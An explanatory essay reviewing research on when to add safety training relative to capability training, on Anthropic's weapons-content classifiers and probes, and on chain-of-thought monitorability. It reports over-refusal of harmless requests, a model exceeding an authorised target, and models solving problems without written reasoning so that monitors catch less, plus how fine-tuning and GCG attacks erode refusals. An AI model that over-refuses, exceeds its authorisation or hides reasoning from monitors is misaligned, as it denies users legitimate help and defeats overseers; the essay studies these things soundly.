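*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning in a safety stage that also included mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems. The training program checked the answers to mathematics problems and ran the code for programming problems. For harmful requests, another AI model scored whether the reasoning assessed the danger, whether anything harmful appeared, whether the answer agreed with the reasoning, and whether the refusal offered useful advice. These scores are "verifiable" only in a loose sense, since they depend on that model's judgment.

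One method computes, at each training step, the weight change that would most improve safety and the one that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change. For example, if reasoning improves to the right and the safety change points three units left and four units up, the method keeps only the four units up. When the training steps are small, this protects reasoning as measured on the sampled problems, but it cannot guarantee that every skill survives.

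Safety training cut the failures of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on a set of jailbreaks from 46.8% to 1.6%, while its average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge barely changed, from 65.5% to 64.8%. But the trained model seems to be a version that refused 47.7% of harmless requests, up from 4.7% before the training, since their safety scores match. When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests to the training, these refusals fell to 22.3% and jailbreak failures rose to 4.4%.

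The training also included new reasoning problems, which could have hidden part of the loss.

| Method and model | Reasoning, before and after | Harmful answers, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten examples, s1.1-32B | 68.4% → 60.1% | 59.5% → 2.7% | Not reported |
| Rewritten examples and low-rank updates, s1.1-7B | 57.8% → 59.2% | 55.1% → 4.7% | Not reported |
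| Model's own examples, Qwen3-4B | 74.5% → 77.2% | 38.2% → 9.6% | 0.8% → 2.8% |
| Model's own examples, DeepSeek 8B | 67.7% → 67.6% | 52.3% → 27.1% | 0.4% → 1.6% |
| Verifiable rewards, DeepSeek 7B | 65.5% → 64.8% | 46.8% → 1.6% | 4.7% → 47.7% |

The tests differ between methods, so only the changes within a row are comparable. These changes show that most of the loss in the 2025 experiment came from the training method, and that some models can become much safer without reasoning worse. But where harmful answers fell below 5%, either the models refused many more harmless requests or the researchers did not report how many they refused.

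### Twelve versions of OLMo 3

These experiments add a short safety stage to a finished reasoning model, whereas developers usually train a model in several longer stages. Outsiders can rarely see what happens between those stages, but the developers of OLMo 3 released intermediate versions. Latif and colleagues tested twelve versions with 7 billion parameters on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate.

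Two main branches start from the same pretrained model. The Instruct branch answers directly, and the Think branch reasons before answering. Both go through fine-tuning on example answers, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of unsafe answers, first on SORRY-Bench and then on AILuminate.

| Stage | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|
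| Pretrained model | 39.0%, 35.4% | 39.0%, 35.4% |
| Example answers | 3.0%, 4.8% | 8.9%, 13.8% |
| Pairs of answers | 5.3%, 8.9% | 12.2%, 18.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9%, 9.8% | 7.6%, 15.3% |

Most of the drop in unsafe answers came in the first stage, and the second stage reversed part of it in both branches. The Instruct model was safest after the first stage, and its rate of unsafe answers on AILuminate had doubled by the end. A developer who tested only the pretrained and final versions would see a large improvement and miss the later increase.

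The Think branch was less safe at every stage, but this does not prove that reasoning training was the cause, because the branches were trained on different data and for different goals.

The other five versions had reinforcement learning straight after pretraining. The share of their answers on SORRY-Bench that were unsafe ranged from 10.3%, for the version trained to follow instructions, to 55.7%, for the version trained on general tasks. Versions at the same stage of training can therefore differ greatly in safety, depending on what they are trained on.

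### Why a single order cannot test the sequence claim

Huang and colleagues trained for reasoning first and safety second. They did not train a model with the same two stages in reverse, so their results don't establish that this is the wrong order or that the later stage always prevails.

The published results are compatible with three different outcomes if the original Qwen model were given the 1,000 short refusals first and the reasoning training second. If it ended up with 32.5% accuracy and 0.8% harmful answers, as in the original experiment, order would not matter, even though each stage damages the other's results. If it ended up with 63% accuracy and 60% harmful answers, the later stage would have overwritten the earlier one. If it reached 60% accuracy with 5% harmful answers, training for safety first would be clearly better.

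The original Qwen model had already learned to refuse most harmful requests before reasoning training eroded that behavior. Comparing this earlier safety training with the later 1,000 examples would not isolate the effect of timing, because the earlier training used different data, in unknown amounts, as part of a much longer process.

The OLMo 3 results have the same limitation. Unsafe answers became more common after training on pairs of answers, but no version went through that stage before training on example answers. The data in that stage may have caused this, in which case the increase would occur wherever developers put the stage.

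A fair test would also include a third copy that trains on both kinds of data mixed together. If the mixed model did as well as the better of the two sequences, the developer would not need to choose an order. The researchers should also repeat each run, since the differences between the copies may be no larger than the differences between two runs of the same sequence.

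## Starting safety training earlier or later

A developer can add safety data long before the reasoning stage, at any point during pretraining, when a model trains on hundreds of billions of tokens (words or parts of words). In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model four times, on 600 billion tokens each time. They introduced safety data at the start of one run, after 20% of the tokens in another, after 60% in a third, and never in the fourth.

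### Rewritten text, refusals and warning tags

Sam and colleagues took their safety data from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which rated web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5. A language model rewrote pages rated 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining what was sensitive or dangerous about them. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Pages rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. *Safety Pretraining* then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

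The third method, warning tags, keeps harmful text in the data but inserts a marker at about 5% of the positions in that text. The model learns to predict the marker as it would any other token. If it gives the marker a high probability while writing an answer, the answer is probably turning harmful.

A search method called SafeBeam uses this signal. Ordinary sampling picks each new token at random from the ten most likely ones, favouring the likelier ones. SafeBeam instead develops ten versions of the answer side by side. At each step it discards the half of the candidates most likely to continue with the warning marker, then keeps the most probable of the rest. It would usually drop a fluent continuation with a 30% chance of the marker in favour of a clumsier one with a 2% chance. SafeBeam needs more computing power per answer, and it can work only if the model has learned where the marker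 belongs.

Each model trained only on text rated harmless until the safety data was added. The "100%" model trained only on text rated harmless throughout, which amounts to filtering out all harmful material.

| Safety data starts after | Harmless text only | Mixture with safety data | Average capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 600 billion tokens | 37.2% |
| 20% | 120 billion tokens | 480 billion tokens | 36.7% |
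| 60% | 360 billion tokens | 240 billion tokens | 35.6% |
| 100% | 600 billion tokens | 0 | 36.1% |

### The best start depended on how the model wrote

Sam and colleagues measured attack success rates at three points in training. They first gave the base model the beginning of a harmful text and checked whether it continued it. They tested again after instruction training, which included some refusals, and once more after a single training pass through GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. They also attacked the models with refusal-breaking strings generated by GCG.

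The rates appear only in charts, without exact numbers. The chart scales run to 35% for base models, 6% after instruction training and 60% after training on mathematics. Instruction training therefore made all four models look safe, and the mathematics training brought back much of the harmful behaviour. The table shows which starting point for safety training gave the lowest rate.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
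|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

According to the paper's abstract, earlier interventions generally give more robust models. This fairly describes the SafeBeam results, except under the GCG attack. With ordinary sampling, starting safety training after a delay was often better than starting it immediately. The base model that never saw safety data was the least safe of the four.

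Starting safety training earlier did not make the models noticeably more cautious. On harmless requests, models that started earlier refused slightly less often under ordinary sampling. Under SafeBeam they refused slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more helpful.

A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity also distinguished safe from unsafe text best when the tags had been there from the beginning. This could help a developer monitor the model, but it is weak evidence of safer behaviour, because Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models still identified harmful requests almost perfectly after becoming more likely to comply with them.

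### One trivia test behind most of the capability gap

The model with safety data from the start had the highest average capability, 1.6 points above the model that started at 60%. Sam and colleagues list seven tests, and TriviaQA accounts for about 1.0 of the 1.6 points because the gap on that test was about seven points. On the other six tests, the gap averages about 0.7 points.

Rewritten pages could explain a gap in factual knowledge, because they preserve facts from harmful pages that harmless text leaves out, and the model that started earliest trained on them for longest. But the model that never trained on them scored half a point higher on average than the one that started at 60%, so this can't explain the whole pattern. Differences this small could also come from chance variation between training runs. The results suggest that adding safety data early reduces capability little or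 not at all at this size, but they don't show that safety data raises capability in general.

### An earlier start also means more safety data

The paper's abstract describes the data as fixed, with only the timing varied. In a note on limitations, however, Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models with an earlier start saw more of the rewritten text and refusals. The amount follows directly from the start:

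tokens of the safety mixture = 600 billion × (1 − starting point)

The model that started at 0% was trained on two and a half times as much of the mixture as the one that started at 60%. If more safety data makes a model safer, the model that started earliest should be the safest even if timing has no effect. The difference in the amount of data is enough to explain most of the SafeBeam results, since a model trained on more tags should predict them better.

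It does not explain the results under ordinary sampling, where models with less safety data often did better. Perhaps a model learns more from safety data once it has learned language well. There may also have been too much safety data. The mixture includes harmful text with warning tags, and under ordinary sampling a model might reproduce the harmful text along with its tags. SafeBeam would avoid those passages, so adding more tagged text could help with SafeBeam but do harm under ordinary sampling.

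The gaps may also be partly due to chance. The published error margins for ordinary sampling come from generating answers five times, so they reflect randomness in generating answers but apparently not in pretraining. A second model that started safety training at the same point could turn out safer or less safe.

The three models that received safety data all ended their training on the same mixture. Their earlier training used either more of that mixture or harmless text. No model trained on the safety mixture first and harmless text afterwards, so the experiment varies when safety data starts and how much there is, but does not test the sequence claim.

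*Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, a Manifund page about a grant proposal, cites the study as evidence that early alignment is "sensitive to intervention timing". A safer conclusion is that the choice of starting point made a difference, for reasons that may include timing.

### Why the last stage has an advantage

Forgetting during reasoning training can weaken a model's refusals. This forgetting gives an advantage to whichever training stage comes last. *JT-Safe-V2* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as most likely when the new data differs greatly from the old.

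A toy model with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose that safety data pulls the weight towards 1, capability data pulls it towards 0, and each stage covers 90% of the remaining distance:

weight after a stage = target + 0.1 × (weight before − target)

The weight starts at 0.5. If safety training comes first, the weight rises to 0.95 and then falls to about 0.10 during capability training. If capability training comes first, it falls to 0.05 and then rises to about 0.91 during safety training. The order matters this much only because the model ends up close to whatever it learned last, so these results don't show that capability is a good foundation for safety.

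If both versions then go through the same third stage, with a target of 0.3, they end at about 0.28 and 0.36, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.81 to 0.08. An advantage that comes only from being last fades as training continues. A real model has billions of weights and can often satisfy two goals at once, so it may forget less than this. But any comparison of two orders that stops right after the second stage can make a temporary advantage look like a lasting one.

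How much a model forgets also depends on how it was first trained. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, by Watts, Li and colleagues, links forgetting to the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. Feng and colleagues keep the size of the training steps constant, average saved versions of the model and start each new stage from the best result. Many developers instead shrink the steps as training goes on, so swapping the order of two datasets would also change how strongly the model learns from each.

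### Safety pretraining changes the content

Maini and colleagues wanted safety to survive later training, so they too tested their models after training them on GSM8K, a set of math problems. Before that, all the models in the table had received the same instruction training, which included refusals.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
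| Only text rated harmless | 43.8% |
| Harmless text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

With warning tags and SafeBeam as well, the rate was about 8%. Even before any post-training, the safety-pretrained base model had a lower attack success rate than the standard one (11% versus 44%).

The comparison shows that an early safety stage can have an effect that later mathematics training does not remove. Because these models were trained on different material, not the same material in a different order, it does not show that the same text would have helped less at the end of pretraining.

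Maini and colleagues come closest to testing timing when they compare warning tags added in pretraining with tags added only in fine-tuning. After the mathematics training, the attack success rate was about 8% with the early tags and about 30% with the late ones. But this difference may not be due to timing alone. Pretraining is far longer than fine-tuning, so the model with early tags was trained on many more of them. The model with late tags also had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten pages and refusals.

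Safety pretraining seems to reduce capability only slightly. On nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the safety-pretrained models did about as well as those trained on unfiltered text. The evidence on over-refusal is less clear. Maini and colleagues mention a modest loss of helpfulness in their introduction, but they found none when they tested 300 harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) later found that the released model refused to plan a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare and to design an advertisement for nappies. Two examples don't show how often the model refuses harmless requests, but a test built from dangerous-sounding questions could easily miss refusals of requests this ordinary.

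Li and colleagues argue that safe data is not enough, because a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something dangerous. They insert short comments into the pretraining text at regular intervals to train the model to judge whether the preceding passage is safe. The attack success rate for their base model fell from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% with a second version of the method. Their untreated model already had a lower rate than Maini and colleagues' safety-pretrained model on what appears to be the same test, so the two teams' results are not directly comparable. This study, too, compares adding safety material at an early stage with leaving it out.

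### Removing knowledge instead of teaching refusal

In Maini and colleagues' experiment, a model trained only on harmless text was slightly less safe than one trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that a model trained without harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. The difference was five points, with only one model trained each way, so its direction is uncertain, but filtering alone clearly brought no large benefit.

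This does not settle the case for removing specific dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) took that approach, and Sam and colleagues cite it as an example of filtering for biological risks. Its subtitle describes the result as "tamper-resistant safeguards" for models whose weights anyone can download. The two kinds of filtering have different aims. An attack success rate mostly shows whether a model will comply with a harmful request, while removing biological knowledge is meant to keep the model from giving useful help even if it complies.

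Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data should protect a model for longer than training it to refuse. Later training on school mathematics can weaken a habit of refusing, but it cannot teach the model how to grow a dangerous virus. Someone could still restore the knowledge by retraining the model on the missing biology. Filtering may also remove facts that medical researchers need, whereas refusal training leaves those facts in the model.

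Filtering changes which texts a model is trained on, but not their order. To test the effect of timing, researchers would have to train one model on a set of dangerous texts in the first half of pretraining and another on the same texts in the second half. If models forget much of what they learn early, the first model should retain less of this material at the end.

### A safety stage between pretraining and post-training

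*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results for capability. Mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training, and the model still learns to predict text, but from a smaller, more carefully chosen set. Zhao and colleagues began with about 185,000 requests, 23% of them harmful. For each request, the base model itself wrote a short document and a chain of reasoning that covered what the user wanted, the relevant facts and the likely consequences of answering. Another model rejected poor examples, leaving about 200 million tokens.

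They used the same format for a mathematics problem and for an attempt to steal a password. They propose that recognising a harmful request takes the same skills as solving an ordinary task, so practice at one should help with the other. The table shows results for three Qwen3 models. The last column gives attack success after later fine-tuning on general examples only, with and without the safety stage.

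| Model | Attack success, before and after mid-training | General capability, before and after | Attack success after general fine-tuning, with and without mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 30.4% → 8.4% | 29.8% → 58.6% | 11.2%, 26.3% |
| 4 billion parameters | 34.1% → 6.6% | 47.6% → 73.1% | 7.6%, 13.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 25.4% → 4.9% | 70.3% → 77.1% | 5.1%, 11.6% |

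Attack success fell by 72% to 81%, and capability rose in every model. The results are convincing evidence that the training stage as a whole reduced attack success. They are weaker evidence that the safety data improved capability, because 77% of the requests were ordinary ones, including mathematics problems with answers. The starting models had also had no instruction training, so part of the capability gain may come from learning to answer questions in the expected form, much as InstructGPT's training led people to prefer its answers to GPT-3's.

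A comparison after fine-tuning supports this suspicion. When Zhao and colleagues skipped the safety stage and fine-tuned the base models on examples written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, half of them about safety, capability reached 60.0%, 68.1% and 78.3%. With the safety stage and fine-tuning on the models' own examples, it reached 60.9%, 74.9% and 78.1%. Only the middle model was clearly more capable with the safety stage. The stage still made all three much safer, without an obvious loss of capability.

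The proportion of harmful requests also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on harmful requests, attack success fell to zero, but over-refusal rose sharply and capability dropped. Making about a quarter of the requests harmful gave the best balance, which suggests that safety and capability improve together only when training covers both.

The last column of the table suggests that the safety lasted, but the later fine-tuning was gentler than it looks. Its general examples used the same reasoning format as the safety stage and came with an instruction to be safe and consider consequences. Attacks succeeded less often after this fine-tuning than before it, even against models without mid-training. Later reinforcement learning was a somewhat harder test. Leaving out safety prompts and rewards lowered the 4-billion-parameter base model's safety score by 13.2 points, compared with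 1.4 points for the mid-trained version.

Zhao and colleagues also used one set of reasoning examples in two ways on the 4-billion-parameter model. Attack success was 22.8% with the examples as fine-tuning data and 7.5% with them as mid-training data. Both versions received the examples directly after pretraining, so they differed in training method rather than timing. In mid-training, the model learned to predict every token, including the user's request, and processed the data once in long blocks. In the paper's fine-tuning set-up, it learned to predict only the answers and processed each example separately, three times. The study as a whole adds an early stage without swapping it with a later one, so it doesn't show whether safety training works better earlier.

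### Swapping the order

Testing the sequence claim properly would take little more than these teams already had. Sam and colleagues trained their third model on 360 billion tokens of harmless text and then on 240 billion tokens of the safety mixture. The missing comparison is a model trained on the same safety mixture first and the same harmless text second, so that only the order differs. A further model could be trained on all the data shuffled together. Each run of this size took six or seven days on 32 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or about 5,000 processor-hours.

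Repeating every version five times would take around 75,000 processor-hours, which is a lot for a university. Testing the order of data in mid-training needs far less computing. Zhao and colleagues shuffled harmful and ordinary requests together, but a new experiment could put the harmful requests first for one group of models and last for another. One run with the 4-billion-parameter model took nine hours on a workstation with four processors. Five runs of each order and five shuffled runs would take less than six days, not counting later training and testing. The training steps would have to stay the same size throughout, so that neither kind of data gets larger ones.

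The researchers would test safety, capability and over-refusal after both stages, then give all 15 models the same further training on harmless mathematics and test them again. The invented attack success rates below show why the second test is necessary.

| Order | After both stages | After mathematics, if only recency mattered | After mathematics, if early safety lasts longer |
|---|---|---|---|
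| Safety, then capability | 20% | 25% | 22% |
| Capability, then safety | 5% | 23% | 35% |
| Shuffled | 8% | 24% | 30% |

Before the mathematics training, the models that had safety training last look four times as safe as those that had it first. That lead disappears after the mathematics training, in the third column, and becomes a deficit in the fourth because only the late safety training was shallow. A developer who tested the models only before the mathematics training would therefore choose the wrong order. The safety-first models' eventual advantage would be the closest parallel in AI to the sand cone model's claim about quality, provided that these models were also at least as capable.

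## Filters and readable reasoning in deployed systems

Later training can weaken a model's refusals, but it doesn't affect a filter that runs as a separate model and screens requests and answers. A developer can add such a filter after all the training has finished. In use, the filter takes extra computing power, slows answers and blocks some harmless requests.

### Anthropic's first filters

Anthropic built filters to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to write example requests and answers, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One checks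 each request. The other scores the answer after every token and cuts it off if the score gets too high, so users can read the answer while it is still being checked.

The prototype resisted attacks well but refused too many requests to be usable. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and in an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

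Sharma and colleagues then described many more kinds of harmless content in the constitution, varied the training data more and reset the thresholds for blocking. The improved filters covered the same full range of weapons as the prototype and blocked about 1.74% of traffic, and fewer attacks succeeded against them than against the prototype. Since the same team soon improved both protection and usefulness, the prototype must have been well short of the best possible combination of the two.

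The paper's best-known figures come from a narrower version that covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to less than 5%. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true increase could be about 0.2 to 0.55 points.

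In a sample of the human attacks, training the model to be harmless lowered the success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding the prototype's two filters lowered it to 0.5%.

### Why the next version cost so much less

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an older system of this kind alongside three newer designs. In the table, each attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions counts as a serious failure of the system.

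| Design | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious failures per million attack attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the request | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter first, then a costlier one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe first, then a costlier filter if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

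The first change halved the rate of serious failures but increased the computing power used by half. The next design kept the protection and cut computing use by more than 80%. It ran everything through a lightweight filter and passed only about a tenth of the traffic to one that needed more computation. A comparison of only the original design and the first change would have suggested that better protection takes more computing power.

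The last design replaced the first filter with a probe, a simple formula that multiplies the numbers in the main model's internal activity by weights and adds up the results. The main model has already computed these numbers to write its answer, so the probe needs almost no extra computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter filter. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter, and the system then combines their scores. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either alone.

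If the older system added roughly 23.7% to the cost of running a model, as the 2025 version did, the newest one adds less than 1%. Some of this saving was not yet possible when the first paper appeared in January 2025. Updating the costlier filter cut the cost to a third, partly by running it more efficiently and partly by moving to a newer small model that Anthropic had not released by then. The probe accounts for an eightfold saving. Sharma and colleagues had already mentioned probes as another safeguard that their data could train, though Cunningham and colleagues still had to work out how to train a good one. Much of the original cost therefore came from the system's design and was not necessary for protection.

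The gain in protection is less certain than the saving. The newest design had one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, and the older one had 13 in 695,000. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four failures, so the newest design's single failure could be luck. The attackers' questions and rewards also changed between tests.

In Cunningham and colleagues' own tests, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% with the older system to 0.05% with theirs. They compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger. The newest design also refused slightly more than the two before it, so a developer choosing among these designs might still have to accept a few more refusals to save computing power.

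Filters depend on capability more than they trade off against it. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms, and a probe can use only the distinctions that the main model has already learned to make. Filters add little to capability in return, since a better filter doesn't make the main model better at mathematics. But it may let a developer widely release a scientifically capable model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

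### A small rate over a million requests

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in every million requests, and a rate of 0.38% means 3,800. Suppose 20 of the million requests are dangerous and the filter stops 19 of them. At the lower rate, the other 481 refusals are false alarms, or about 25 for every dangerous request stopped. At the higher rate, 3,781 refusals are false alarms, or about 199 for every dangerous request stopped. If dangerous requests are rare enough, most of the requests that even an accurate filter stops will be harmless.

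The false alarms affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate filter did. If 10,000 of the million requests concern chemistry or biology and account for half of the 481 false alarms, the filter will wrongly block about 2.4% of them. The rate for other requests will be about 0.024%, a hundred times lower. A filter can therefore barely affect most users and still make the model noticeably worse for a chemist. This is the same kind of loss as over-refusal caused by training, although the developer can reduce it without retraining the main model.

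Small false-alarm rates also matter more when an AI agent makes many requests in one task. If a task takes 200 requests and each has an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, about 10% of tasks will have at least one. At 0.38%, more than half will. In practice, false alarms cluster in certain subjects, so most tasks would have a lower risk than this and some would have a much higher one.

### Why written reasoning helps oversight

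A filter for weapons content is little help when an agent cheats on a programming task or exceeds its instructions. A reasoning model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers, may reveal what the model is trying to do. A second model can read this text and flag problems.

A model's written reasoning is informative because the model depends on it to solve hard problems. It can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it writes down intermediate results and builds on them, much as a person does on paper. If a harmful plan requires more computation than the model can do for one token, at least part of the plan should appear in the text.

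OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this in 24 settings. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated or relied on a hint. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found that monitors caught a larger share of hidden side tasks when they could read the model's reasoning. The gain was more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5 but much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

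Capability training helped create readable reasoning, which is a safety property. Reinforcement learning rewarded models for reaching correct answers, and long written reasoning helped them do so. OpenAI found that models that reason longer are generally easier to monitor. In two of its large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability at first rose largely alongside capability, then changed little.

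### Paying for a smaller model that writes more

Increasing the model's size has the opposite effect, because a larger model does more computing for each token and so can do more of its thinking internally. OpenAI trained a family of models on the same reinforcement learning problems, varying their pretraining compute by a factor of up to about 100, and compared them at equal levels of capability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

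The invented numbers below illustrate what this would cost a developer. The large model has ten times as many parameters as the small one, so each token costs about ten times as much to produce.

| Choice | Tokens written | Computing cost | Score on tasks | Misbehaviour caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 2,000 | 1 | 70% | 50% |
| Small model, long reasoning | 40,000 | 2 | 70% | 80% |
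| Large model, longer reasoning | 4,000 | 2 | 73% | 55% |

The small model matches the first choice's score but uses twice the computing power. It scores three points lower than the third choice, which uses the same computing power as the small model. OpenAI calls both the extra computing and the lost capability a "monitorability tax". The second comparison is a stricter test for a trade-off because it holds computing power fixed.

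Users may also wait longer for the small model, because even if it writes each token five times as fast, its 40,000 tokens take four times as long as the large model's 2,000. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison. It also trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. The capability tests covered the same subjects as the training (mathematics, science and programming), so the tax could be larger on unfamiliar tasks.

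Asking models follow-up questions may take less compute than having them reason for longer. OpenAI's researchers asked models questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint. This generally made the models easier to monitor, especially those that had reasoned briefly, and the new reasoning was more useful to monitors than the models' direct replies. A developer can ask these questions only in suspicious cases, rather than have the model reason at length every time. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that some of the extra compute used to make models easier to monitor is avoidable.

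### Solving problems without writing

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) left open which model designs and which kinds of training would make reasoning harder to monitor. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues link the problem to pretraining itself. Developers measure progress in pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better:

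perplexity = e^(−average logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token)

Wang and colleagues found that lower perplexity improves a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps, as do some changes to its architecture. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up, though the study's measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

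This conflict is more direct than forgetting between training stages, because developers can reduce forgetting by mixing in other data or changing fewer weights, whereas lowering perplexity is the purpose of pretraining. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and monitorability, and asks leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. A correlation across models can't fully separate the effect of perplexity from that of other differences between them. draganover also points to reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a looped design, in which the model can run the same layers repeatedly before writing a token.

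*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated." Without writing out steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only problems that would take at most about six, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

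An increase from six minutes to 40 is nearly three doublings. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimate that the length of tasks models can complete without written reasoning had been doubling about once a year. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different measures and Astra is only one model, but the rise is much larger than the earlier trend would suggest.

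Ward and colleagues also note that the length of tasks models can complete by any means has been doubling every few months. The longest tasks should therefore still require written reasoning, and the institute finds that monitoring remains useful for misbehaviour that requires a lot of reasoning. But a given harmful act doesn't become harder as models improve. If planning it takes the equivalent of 20 minutes of a student's work, a model that can do only six minutes' worth without writing has to write out its plan, while a model that can do 40 does not.

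Models may also be gaining control over the content of their reasoning. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about that content, and that more post-training made them worse. Wang and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. OpenAI's result was reassuring about the models of the time, but the limit was evidently not fixed.

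GPT-6 Astra shows that one safety property can improve while another gets worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls Astra "our most aligned model" and reports that it never went beyond an authorised target in a new test, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards. But OpenAI's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The improvement in behaviour may be real, but this makes it harder to confirm.

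Training may recover some of the lost readability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. This stage improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. But reasoning can predict an answer without having produced it, so this training may not reveal the thinking of a model that no longer needs to write its reasoning down.

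If such repairs fall short, keeping reasoning readable will probably mean giving up more capability as pretraining improves. A developer that insists on readable reasoning would have to keep using models that still need to write their reasoning down, and would fall further behind competitors with each generation.

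## AI companies and the order in which they build safeguards

A developer can also fall behind by moving staff, computing power or time from capability work to safety work, even if safety and capability don't conflict inside any model. In August 2026, the blogger thezvi quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. A month earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn a popular internal system for further testing. An employee also quoted by thezvi said this slowed the company's own acceleration. Neither Altman nor the employee gave a figure for how much capability work was slowed.

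### Capability thresholds

Several companies try to protect safety work by publishing safety frameworks, which are policies on catastrophic risk that fix the order of work in advance. A framework names capability thresholds, such as being able to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. It also names the safeguards the company must have in place before it releases a model that reaches a threshold or trains it further. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund).

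A rule that a company must bring a safeguard up to a stated standard before moving on can make sense even if the sequence claim is false. A filter built a month after release may work just as well as one built before, but people could misuse the model during that month. The closest parallel in manufacturing is Nakane's idea of minimum levels, because the safeguard only has to reach the stated standard.

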